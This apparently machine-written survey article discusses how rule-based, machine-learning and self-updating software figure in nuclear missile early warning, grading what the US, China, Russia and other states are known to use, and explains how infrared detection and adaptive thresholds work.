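# Machine learning and self-optimising systems in nuclear early warning and deterrence

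## Nuclear early warning and systems that adjust themselves

Nuclear early warning is the detection and assessment of a missile attack after launch. Satellites and radars supply the data, computers sort it, and military officers judge whether to tell their head of government that an attack is under way. Computers have been used in air and missile defence since the 1950s, at first only with rules that people wrote. Machine learning instead sets a program's internal values by fitting them to data. Some learning systems, called self-optimising systems, keep changing their own settings to improve a measured score. This is a problem for anyone who has to rely on their warnings, because the program may no longer behave as it did when engineers last tested it.

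Governments keep most details of these systems secret. The United States has the fullest public record, which consists of a few official documents, summaries for Congress and think-tank studies, so the American system serves as the example here. Russia's system is similar in scale and China's is much simpler, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

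### From launch to decision

When a missile is launched from a silo in Russia towards the United States, its engines burn for the first few minutes and the hot exhaust gives off infrared light. The United States detects that heat with the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites in high orbits. The Washington think tank CSIS reports that the satellites image the whole surface of the Earth every ten seconds. Detections go to a military space command in Colorado and then to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, say detection happens within minutes of liftoff.

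Once the engines cut out, the missile coasts through space and gives off far less heat. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it. A radar bounces radio waves off an object, so something that might cause a false alarm in a heat sensor, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds, is unlikely to produce a matching radar track. This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, the rule that "two independent information sources using different physical principles" must agree before anyone treats an attack as real (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

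The next step is assessment. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, gives the public an unusual view of it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted copy that the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom-of-information law. Newer orders may have replaced the instruction. STRATCOM divides the work into three roles: detection, which means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare; discrimination, which means working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its interests; and notification, which means passing the result to command centres. NORAD's commander judges attacks on North America, and STRATCOM steps in when a regional command cannot make the assessment for its own area.

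Accounts differ on where in this chain the second sensor matters. Saltini and colleagues write that no alert goes out until two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The wording that Hayes reproduces seems to allow a single sensor system to notify command centres, in which case the second sensor would affect the assessment but not the first report.

If the event looks like an attack, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary, the country's most senior military officer and other commanders. They describe what the sensors have found, assess it and explain the options. An aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM for an alternative, and then proves his identity with codes from a card. Nobody else has to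 agree to the order, and Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council policy.

For American missiles to leave before an attack lands, every step from detection to launch has to fit within the attacking missiles' flight time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a long-range missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to shore in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

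That estimate implies that the other steps take at least twenty minutes of a half-hour flight. If they took even roughly as long against a submarine-launched missile, the president would have no time to decide. Either those steps go much faster in that case, or launching before impact is not possible.

### Why deterrence leans on warning

The people, procedures and equipment in this chain are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. The American system has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces, and managing them through training, deployment and maintenance. Cortino and Murphy describe the standard for NC3 as "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out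 a president's order to launch, but no weapon may ever launch or explode by accident or without such an order, and these two requirements are in tension.

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat deters only if the other side expects retaliation even after a surprise strike on missile silos and command posts. One way to ensure retaliation is launch on warning, in which a state fires its nuclear weapons after it detects an attack but before the attack lands, so that the incoming warheads hit empty silos. American writers also use the phrase "launch under attack". Knight-Boyle lists it as a separate term, but the Congressional Research Service uses it for the option to fire before most of the attacking warheads have detonated, which is nearly the same thing.

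A state that relies on launch under attack needs a warning system that detects real attacks and doesn't raise false alarms. If the system misses an attack, the state loses the option to launch before the missiles land. A false alarm could start the war that deterrence exists to prevent, and American and Soviet systems have both produced them. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) see a contradiction that sustains the danger. The need for assured retaliation pushes governments towards launch under attack, but a malfunction under that posture can kill millions. They think AI might help ease the contradiction by making warning more reliable. They add that a government confident in its ability to predict escalation might also take risks that uncertainty would otherwise have discouraged.

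Analysts disagree about how much deterrence depends on prompt launch. Missile submarines at sea might well survive an attack on American territory, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president could wait. Waiting gives leaders time to understand events and makes retaliation for a false alarm less likely, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* points out, but it also means absorbing any real strike, with catastrophic results. Defenders of prompt launch reply that the president is always free to delay, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. They also argue that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. That last argument doesn't address false alarms reported with high confidence, which are the main concern with software whose confidence comes from a statistical fit.

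Engineers also cannot eliminate false alarms. In the instruction that Hayes analyses, STRATCOM accepts that each warning role has a rate of anomalous reports, which its staff can adjust but "can never" eliminate. They adjust it according to the threat. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, commanders chose "assured" warning, putting speed first and accepting more false reports. In peacetime an operator there must take two separate actions to release a warning message, such as pressing the release button twice, but in a crisis the site commander may drop the second action. For an attack on the American homeland, STRATCOM demands "unambiguous" information, a standard that Hayes thinks real data seldom meet.

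### Four grades of software

In those examples, people set the balance between speed, misses and false alarms. A self-optimising system could set that balance itself, but whether it does depends on the kind of software. A junk-mail filter illustrates the four grades of software that matter here.

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote and does not learn from data. An example is an email filter that discards every message containing the words "lottery winner". Saltini and colleagues, working from open sources, describe similar software for American missile alerts, which classifies and escalates an alert when the data pass a preset threshold, for instance by showing a strong heat signature or a ballistic path.

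A frozen model is made by machine learning but stops learning once its training ends. To make a junk mail filter, for example, engineers give a training program a million messages that people have marked as junk or not junk. The program adjusts the filter's internal values until the filter sorts those messages well, and the company then ships it with the values fixed. The filter will give the same answer for the same message five years later.

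A model retrained between releases changes only when a new version comes out. An email company, for example, collects the junk messages that users reported over a month, retrains its spam filter with them and releases a new version, whose values stay fixed until the next release. A self-updating model changes while in use. A spam filter of this kind adjusts its values slightly each time the user drags a message into the junk folder, and uses the new values to sort the next message.

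Retrained and self-updating models are both self-optimising, though to different degrees, because a mathematical procedure picks new settings that score better. People can test a retrained model and refuse to release it. A self-updating model changes without this check unless its builders add one, so the version in use is no longer the one that engineers tested.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than their definitions. Over a decade, a frozen model that a contractor replaces every three years is a retrained model. A rule-based system is also self-optimising if an optimiser tunes its thresholds overnight, even though people wrote every rule in it.

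### Objectives and autonomy

"Scoring better" needs a score. The objective of a learning system is the measured quantity that its builders set it up to raise or lower. For the junk-mail filter it might be the share of messages sorted wrongly. For a missile-warning program, a very simple objective would be a cost to keep as low as possible:

cost = (a × number of misses) + (b × number of false alarms)

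People choose the weights *a* and *b*, and the optimising procedure does not change them. If *a* is 100 times *b*, the program will select settings that produce as many as 100 extra false alarms for each miss they avoid. Anything its builders left out of the formula, such as the minutes an officer loses checking a bad alert, has no effect on which settings it selects.

Self-optimisation and autonomy are easy to confuse, but a system can have either one without the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human input, and machine learning as an approach to programming. A car's airbag is autonomous because it fires without any action by the driver, but its factory settings never change. A music app that revises its suggestions after every skipped song, but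 plays nothing until the listener presses a button, is self-optimising without being autonomous.

A program in a warning centre could adjust its own settings every night and still only display text on an officer's screen. A promise to keep a person in charge of the launch decision therefore restricts autonomy, but does not stop the software informing that person from changing its own settings.

Nuclear-policy writers have no settled term for systems that adjust themselves. Boulanin and colleagues use "machine learning", which covers frozen models as well as self-updating ones. Saltini and colleagues use "adaptive" to mean that AI tools would keep generating and re-ranking strike options as new intelligence arrives. In that case the plan adapts, but the program that produces it could be frozen. Geist and Lohn discuss "recursively self-improving" AI, a hypothetical machine that raises its own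 intelligence, perhaps beyond the human level, and so changes itself far more than a filter that shifts its threshold.

"Strategic warning" is also used inconsistently. Analysts normally use it for a judgement, made before any launch, that an adversary is preparing to attack. Saltini and colleagues also apply it to the detection of launches. STRATCOM's definition, a notice that hostilities "may be imminent", can cover warning times from minutes to days or longer, and Hayes criticises it for conflating the two ideas. The difference matters for software because a missile launch leaves a physical trace that sensors can measure, but an intention to attack may not.

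### Complacents, alarmists and subversionists

Experts disagreed early on about whether AI belongs anywhere in this chain. In May and June 2017 the research organisation RAND held three workshops at which AI researchers and nuclear specialists discussed how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn sorted the views they heard into three camps. Complacents thought the relevant tasks were so complex, and the data so scarce, that AI would change little. Alarmists thought AI could upset the nuclear balance, and some of them would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. Subversionists worried most that an adversary could trick the AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs.

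The complacents were judging the AI of 2017, and their doubts about what AI can do look weaker now. Their point about data has held up better. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so nobody can train a model on records of one. Geist and Lohn suggest that simulations and wargames might fill some of the gap, and note that human decision-makers lack this experience too.

Subversion can be stabilising or destabilising. A state that trusts its ability to hide missile launchers from an enemy's AI may feel safer and behave more calmly, but one that believes it can blind an enemy's warning system may come to see a first strike as workable. Even if mistaken, that belief could be enough to make it act. The alarmists similarly argued that AI that tracks missile launchers could unsettle a rival merely by seeming to work. A later study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*,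 uses a framework based on this relationship between technical progress and beliefs about that progress to explain how much risk countries will accept when they bring AI into nuclear work.

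## What nuclear-armed states are known to use

A government can fear AI capabilities well beyond those its rival has installed. Outsiders can check such fears only against official statements, purchase requests, contractors' publicity and technical papers, which vary widely in how much they prove. For example, a squadron's formal acceptance of new software shows that it has the software, while a general's promise to Congress of more AI shows only that he wants it.

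This section grades software as deployed, in development, sought or inferred. Software is deployed if operators have it, according to an official document or a credible report, and in development if a government or contractor is building it. It is sought if a government has asked for it but there is no evidence that the government has received it, and inferred if analysts have deduced it from indirect signs. Each grade applies only to the use that the evidence describes. For example, evidence that a tool for watching aircraft is deployed does not show that it is used to judge nuclear attacks.

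### Warning software in the United States

The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA) connects American missile-warning sensors to the command centres where officers assess an attack. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile early warning relies on rule-based software, which identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators to validate. Saltini and colleagues give a matching account, but it adds little confirmation because Mishra and Reiner co-wrote it and both accounts come from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Rule-based automation in American warning still merits the grade "deployed". Neither account establishes whether ITW/AA now uses machine learning to help assess attacks.

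Mishra and Reiner's main example of learning software in warning is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data was previously kept in separate systems. The evidence, a 2021 press report based on NORAD's own account, supports a grade of deployed but is much weaker support for a role in warning of nuclear attack. NORAD also watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, so Pathfinder could be useful even if nobody uses it to assess ballistic missiles. Mishra and Reiner place it within nuclear early warning but do not say how its output reaches the officers who assess an attack.

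The clearest case of machine learning built for missile warning is a program called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official Space Force article, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with some 1,200 "false alarms" for every real event. These are false tracks that an operator has to examine and dismiss, rather than false warnings of attack. To reduce them, a team led by Anita McCorvey, a civilian manager, won $3 million in an internal competition towards a total budget of $5.4 million. The defence company Northrop Grumman develops the software, which compares dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to sort real tracks from false ones as the data arrive.

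In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the algorithms discarded 80% of the false tracks and none of the real ones. At the ratio above, operators would still have to dismiss 240 false tracks for each real one. It is harder to judge how reliably the algorithms keep real tracks, because Sodders does not say how many the trial included. If the trial kept the natural ratio, there were only about 83, and zero misses out of 83 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate as high as 3.5%. The team may have added real tracks, which would make the result stronger.

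The published figures are also hard to reconcile. With 1,200 false tracks for each real one, 6,500 events a month would include five or six real launches. But in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, his Senate testimony as head of that command, Whiting (2026) reported that its sensors detected and tracked over 6,000 missile launches in 2025, or about 500 a month. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East no doubt raised the number, but hardly ninetyfold in two years. Perhaps the 1,200 false tracks were counted before some filtering and the 6,500 events after it. Either way, the two numbers can't be combined to calculate how often American warning goes wrong.

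A more important discrepancy concerns what happens to tracks that the program judges to be false. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that most would never reach a screen. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in early 2024 that the system would show a doubtful object to the operator and leave the decision to that person. A person can catch the program's mistakes if it only labels tracks, but if it removes them, it could discard a real one without anyone noticing. It is hard to see how Stengel's version would deliver the promised cut in workload unless operators can dismiss labelled tracks much faster than unlabelled ones.

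Sodders expected the Space Force to accept the program for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. Reim also reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the program would be added to the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System and enter operational use in 2025. Because these are only plans, the program remains listed as "in development", though it may well be in service by now.

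On 23 September 2025 the Space Force's 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted a new delivery of FORGE, a ground system that will process data from the current infrared satellites and their successors. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation, announced that the delivery improved the speed and accuracy of missile warning. The announcement is official confirmation that FORGE's data processing is deployed, but it is not evidence of machine learning, because conventional software can bring the same gains.

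Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the US Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares to field a new warning architecture. Stengel expects better sensors to produce more false tracks because they are more sensitive. A model trained to recognise clutter in one generation of satellite data will probably need retraining for the next, so hardware changes create as much pressure to keep updating warning software as the enemy does.

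### What American commanders want next

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for data scientists and for advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that adoption was unfinished. His statement is good evidence that STRATCOM wants AI in nuclear systems, but only weakly supports the claim that it already uses AI there.

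In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, the former Pentagon space policy adviser Hays (2026) reads Cotton's words as a sign of momentum but also gives reasons to expect slow progress. Many parts of American NC3 began as analogue technology and are only now becoming digital, which has to happen before a learning program can use their data. He also thinks too many organisations share responsibility for the work, even though STRATCOM formally leads it.

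A year after Cotton's testimony, Whiting promised that Space Command would "aggressively operationalize AI/ML". The command is responsible for the space-based part of missile warning, but he made the promise in a passage about speeding up decisions and coordinating forces in general, and gave no example from missile warning. The closest programs he named were ATLAS, which is now in operation and combines sensor data to track objects in space, and the Maven Smart System, a military data platform his staff are experimenting with. His testimony supports a grade of "sought" for AI in warning.

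In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, DIU complained that existing tools struggle to distinguish objects that are close together, follow emerging threats and keep their models of those threats current. The new software would combine live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports. It would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two.

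DIU wants the engine to attach a confidence score to each alert. The alerts could then go to an analyst who takes part in each decision, to a person who supervises the process, or into an automated workflow. The engine would also pass its output straight to other machines to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". The five-second limit applies only to the software's processing, but with the automated option there might be no human decision after it.

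The request covers space and missile threats and does not by itself show use in NC3. Peck presents it as a missile-defence project, where automation appeals because operators have only moments to decide where to use scarce interceptors. It is still worth following because the same sensors serve missile defence and missile warning, as Whiting told the Senate, and a tool that military staff come to trust for one job may spread to the other. Companies had until 24 September to respond, so the grade is "sought".

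DIU has also asked for a "data fabric", software that lets separate systems share data, to connect the ground equipment of all 13 of the Space Force's mission deltas, which are groups of squadrons. This would seem to include missile warning, because the squadron that accepted FORGE belongs to Mission Delta 4, but that is an inference from the organisation chart. The data fabric, too, is only a request.

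Much of the other AI in American nuclear work is unrelated to warning. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports its use in maintenance of the B-52 bomber and in computer models of the weapons stockpile. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at national laboratories would use its models, partly for nuclear weapons security. Closer to NC3, Saalman reports that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists communications terminals and the president's emergency conferencing system among the places where AI could be used. These uses count as inferred because the Center lists them only as possibilities.

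*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 article by Daniel Boguslaw in The New Republic, argues from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements that AI is entering systems that predict when an adversary will launch a nuclear weapon and identify what to disable first. The military calls such operations "left of launch". Such prediction is strategic warning, and it could be well advanced even if the software that detects actual launches has not changed.

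Specialists disagree about how quickly the Pentagon is adopting nuclear AI. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that it is "clearly taking a back seat" there. Work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. Mishra and Reiner think AI in NC3 is taking shape and gaining momentum. Their main evidence is a change in language. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly, but in 2025 STRATCOM was asking for it.

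Language is a poor guide to what software is installed, and the known programmes fit Scharre and Depp's judgement better. The only machine-learning project clearly aimed at missile-warning data had a budget of $5.4 million, which is tiny for this field. IST is still probably right that integration is under way. Low priority may even make integration harder to see, because a general upgrade can bring AI to warning crews without anyone labelling it nuclear.

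### China

China has the sensors needed to launch on warning, according to the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power. The report assessed that several large radars and a number of infrared satellites can detect incoming long-range missiles in time for China to fire back before they explode, a posture called "early warning counterstrike". A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 is less specific. It mentions capabilities in "strategic early warning", a term that in Chinese military textbooks refers to detecting missiles and stealth aircraft, not to forecasting an attack. The sensors therefore count as deployed, but the evidence comes from a rival's defence department.

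The software is much harder to grade. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, relies on Chinese technical papers. In 2017 and 2018, researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published AI-assisted models that identify a missile by combining its characteristics from several sensors. Other researchers, from units linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, tried to make recognition faster and more automatic. These papers show machine learning for sensor fusion in development, but its use in a Chinese warning centre is only inferred.

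Richter and Tom worry that fusion could weaken dual phenomenology, the practice of checking a warning against two independent types of sensor. If an infrared satellite and a radar each provide a separate assessment, an officer can see whether they agree. A fusion program combines measurements from both into one assessment, such as a 97% chance that the object is a missile. A fault in the satellite data might account for most of that figure, and the officer may have no way to find out. Fusion does reduce the effect of errors in any one sensor, and it keeps working if a sensor fails. But Richter and Tom fear that officers with minutes to act will rely on one confident assessment instead of waiting for two independent ones.

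From this and other signs, Richter and Tom conclude that China likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing an attack. They also cite official praise for a director at a Rocket Force research academy who eliminated security measures that slowed command and control. But PLA researchers have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them, and a 2021 article in the PLA's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation.

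"Likely" seems too strong for this evidence. It shows that Chinese engineers favour speed and data fusion, but they would not discuss a launch procedure in a journal. Even the American instruction that Hayes analysed was released only under freedom-of-information law. Richter and Tom acknowledge that high confidence is not possible, and they name findings that would count against their conclusion, such as separate algorithms for each type of sensor, or evidence that fused results play only a supporting role.

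Saalman's survey also needs careful reading, because its summary claims more than its examples support. The summary lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems in which AI already supports decision making. The radar example in the main text is work that a state-owned missile company began in 2015 to combine data from several radars using deep learning, a method built on many-layered neural networks. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has also reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which can manoeuvre in flight and so do not follow a ballistic path. Both are development projects. A third example, a 2020 military contract for an AI-based "early warning platform", concerns cyberattacks.

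Chinese experts are divided. Some expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Saalman also quotes the former head of a Chinese research centre on internet governance, who fears that in an emergency people would doubt the decisions of opaque AI in nuclear control systems. These opinions are not evidence of what the PLA has installed.

### India, Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

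Indian officials often discuss military AI but say almost nothing about its nuclear uses. Saalman notes that a 2022 defence ministry report covers AI in command, surveillance, logistics and autonomous weapons but never uses the word "nuclear". Indian diplomats have refused to discuss the connection with her. She does find AI in the production of nuclear-capable missiles and in an image processor on the nuclear-capable Rafale fighters that India bought from France. On missile defence, she finds only a few academic papers about what AI might do. India's declared policy of using nuclear weapons only in retaliation makes launching within minutes less important, which may be one reason warning software is so little discussed. No Indian warning system receives a grade for machine learning.

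Russia is the most serious gap in what is known, because its arsenal and warning system are comparable in scale to the American ones. It has modernised its warning system over the past two decades with Voronezh radars and, since 2015, Tundra infrared satellites, but the new hardware doesn't show what software sorts the satellites' detections. President Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world was about AI in general and doesn't show this either. Modern digital sensors make machine learning possible, and a state with Russia's interest in AI has probably at least studied using it for warning, but that is a guess from capability and doesn't meet the standard for "inferred" used for China. Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for retaliating after a strike, is not evidence about warning software, because it belongs to a later stage of the chain.

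Britain hosts one of the radars in the American warning network, so any machine learning that the United States adds to that network could affect the warnings Britain receives. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, the British government promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems. This wording neither confirms nor rules out such use. French industry makes the image processor on India's Rafales, and France flies nuclear-armed Rafales of its own, but processing images faster on an aircraft is a very different task from assessing a missile attack. Britain and France keep most or all of their warheads on submarines, which reduces their need to launch on warning.

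Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, has used a conventional targeting system called Gospel to turn battlefield data into tactical recommendations, according to Mishra and Reiner. Israel also detected real missile attacks in June 2025, when Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at it. Such attacks produce the kind of data that a learning system needs, but it is not known whether Israel has trained one on them.

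Pakistan and North Korea remain ungraded. Neither is known to have infrared warning satellites, and without them a state has little launch data for training a model. Whiting's testimony covers North Korea's missiles, its jamming of satellite signals and its exchange of space technology with Russia, but not AI in its command system. The lack of evidence is only a very weak reason to think that either state's warning and command systems are free of machine learning.

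### Looking for a system that updates itself

Nothing in this public record shows a nuclear warning system that changes its own settings while operating. The table lists the items most closely related to nuclear warning and what is known about how each one changes.

| Item | Grade | Main evidence | How its settings change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missile-alert software | Deployed, as rule-based software | Think-tank accounts, including Mishra and Reiner | People write the rules |
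| NORAD's Pathfinder | Deployed, nuclear role unclear | Press report of NORAD's account | Unknown |
| False Track Reduction | In development, due in service in 2025 | Official article by Sodders; maker's interview with C4ISRNET | People add new weapons and retrain it |
| FORGE data processing | Deployed, machine learning not shown | Official announcement by Space Operations Command | New versions arrive in numbered deliveries |
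| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Sought | Press report by Peck on DIU's request | Not yet decided, as far as is known |
| AI for STRATCOM's decision-making | Sought | Cotton's 2025 testimony | No specific system named |
| Chinese sensor fusion | In development; use in warning inferred | Technical papers cited by Richter and Tom | Unknown |

Among the warning items, the false-track program comes closest to a self-optimising system. Stengel said that when a country modifies a weapon or introduces a new one, "we then have to take those and add them to the training scenarios". People therefore decide what the program learns and when, and they retrain it between releases. Stengel did not suggest that it would learn on its own during a shift.

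The nearest thing to a counter-example is the Next Generation Interceptor, a missile meant to destroy incoming warheads. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit*, a company article, says the interceptor "aims to adopt continuous-learning capabilities", using flight and sensor data to refine its guidance. This is only an aim, and it concerns missile defence rather than warning. The learning may also be less continuous than the phrase suggests. An interceptor is destroyed on its only flight, so it cannot apply what it learned in one engagement to the next. Most of the learning would have to take place on the ground, and the company might then load new settings into the remaining missiles, much like an ordinary update. However, if the ground system kept learning during an attack, the settings could change from one shot to the next.

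A self-updating model does exist elsewhere in the American nuclear establishment. Saalman describes a technique from the Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories that continuously updates a model of a particle accelerator's beam with real-time measurements, so that the model stays accurate as the beam drifts. She thinks such advances could benefit missile defence, among other fields. An accelerator is an easier case than a warning system, because its instruments measure the beam all the time and the model's errors can be detected quickly. Still, the technique shows that a nuclear weapons laboratory already has the expertise to build self-updating models.

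Some wording in the literature could be misread as evidence of more systems that learn in use. Mishra and Reiner list expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, among the uses of AI in NC3 and write that such systems improve with experience. But this is a general definition, and they identify no warning system that improves in this way. They also report that security planners have historically preferred nuclear software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. DIU's request for a "continuously updated understanding" of threats is also ambiguous, because a model that has stopped learning can still use new data to update its picture of the sky. The complaint that existing tools fail to keep threat models current is more suggestive, because a contractor could respond with software that learns in use, though it could equally propose monthly retraining.

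There is enough data to train such systems. American sensors now detect thousands of real launches a year, and staff can often establish afterwards what each one was. A program that sorts tracks could learn from those answers every night. The more likely obstacle is how the Space Force accepts software. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted a particular delivery of FORGE, and that acceptance would mean much less if the software had changed itself by the following week.

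Secrecy makes it hard to know what these states use, and some are more secretive than others. The United States publishes testimony, purchase requests and articles about prize-winning software, so a large programme to build self-updating warning systems would probably leave some trace there, though a small one might not. The table has several unknowns because a press officer would leave out a technical detail like how a model learns, even from an unclassified announcement. Cotton asked for AI platforms "across multiple classifications", which implies that some of the work would be secret from the start. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason to think China has no self-updating warning systems, because the public papers are about research and not about what warning crews use, and for Russia it is almost no reason at all.

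## How sensor data becomes a missile warning

Software sorts through many pixels, dots and paths before a warning reaches a commander. The steps appear in roughly the same order across the open engineering literature, and much of that order follows from physics, though real systems may merge some steps or run them in parallel.

### From heat to a picture of what has changed

The sensor collects infrared light from a large part of the Earth and turns it into a series of images in which each pixel is a brightness value. A missile is far smaller than the patch of ground that one pixel covers, so it appears as a dot. The dot is often dim, according to *Point Source Target Detection and Localization in Single Frame Infrared Imagery* (2023).

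A large missile with its engines burning is bright, though. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates the signal that would reach a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up. The plume of an intercontinental missile gives a signal about 780,000 times the sensor's own noise. For the SR-71, a very fast jet, the ratio is 7.8, and a civilian jet is too faint to detect. The calculation counts only noise inside the instrument, so clouds and sunlight would make all of these harder to detect. Still, even weather satellites pick up rockets. *Thermal signature of an Antares rocket launch*, a post from CIMSS, a satellite-meteorology institute in Wisconsin, shows the heat of a space launch in several infrared bands. The main difficulty with big missiles is therefore telling the dot from other bright things, while cruise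 missiles and warheads whose boosters have burnt out are hard to find at all.

The bright phase lasts only minutes. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) cites presenters from the consultancy Booz Allen, who put the boost and ascent of a long-range missile at about five minutes, or seven to eight for a North Korean one. Its own analysis assumes a boost of three minutes. CSIS reports that the American satellites take one image every ten seconds, which would give 18 images in that time.

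Next the software removes the background. The simplest method subtracts the previous image from the current one, pixel by pixel, so that land and still cloud cancel out and anything that moves or brightens remains. Other methods estimate each pixel's background value from its neighbours and subtract that. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *FeedbackSTS-Det* that the classic filters of this kind work well on uniform backgrounds but poorly on cluttered ones.

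The image left after subtraction still contains several harmless signals. Sunlight glinting off cloud tops and water shows up because the glint shifts as the cloud, the sun or the satellite moves. Flaring fires also appear. If the satellite shakes enough to shift the view by one pixel, the two images no longer line up, and every coastline and cloud edge leaves a bright outline.

### A threshold that resets itself

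The software then selects which of the remaining signals count as detections. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold that counts any pixel with a brightness above, say, 50. But 50 is very bright for the sea at night and quite ordinary for sunlit cloud.

A constant-false-alarm-rate detector, a technique from radar, handles this by working out a new threshold for every pixel from the pixels around it:

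threshold = average of the surrounding pixels + (k × their standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how much the surrounding pixels vary, and engineers choose the value of *k*. The table uses invented brightness values and a *k* of 5.

| | Night sea | Sunlit cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Average of surrounding pixels | 10 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 15 |
| Fixed threshold | 50 | 50 |
| Self-adjusting threshold | 20 | 115 |
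| Pixel with a faint plume, which adds 30 | 40: only the self-adjusting threshold detects it | 70: only the fixed threshold detects it |
| Pixel with a strong plume, which adds 100 | 110: both detect it | 140: both detect it |

Over cloud, the fixed threshold detects the faint plume, but if the cloud's brightness follows a bell curve, about a quarter of its ordinary pixels also exceed 50. A cloud of 10,000 pixels would then produce some 2,500 detections with no missile present. The self-adjusting threshold would produce almost none, but it misses a faint plume over cloud. No setting of *k* avoids this trade-off, because a value low enough to detect the plume would also let more cloud through.

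Engineers call each wrong detection a false alarm, which gives the technique its name. "False detection" is clearer, because a single wrong pixel is very far from a false warning of attack. On a bell curve, a *k* of about 4.75 gives one false detection per million pixels, the rate that *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* adopts. At that rate, a camera with a million pixels that takes an image every ten seconds would produce 8,640 false detections a day. Real clutter has more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the true number would be higher.

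Warning software of this type has adjusted itself for decades, in the sense that nobody chose the 20 or the 115 in the table. Self-adjustment therefore did not arrive with machine learning. People do fix the formula, the value of *k* and the number of neighbours to include. The detector is set to a false-detection rate that people chose and does not search for a better score, so it is at most a borderline case of a self-optimising system. It also keeps no memory from one image to the next. Unlike a self-updating model, it will produce the same thresholds for the same image in ten years' time, and an engineer can work out in advance what it will do against any background.

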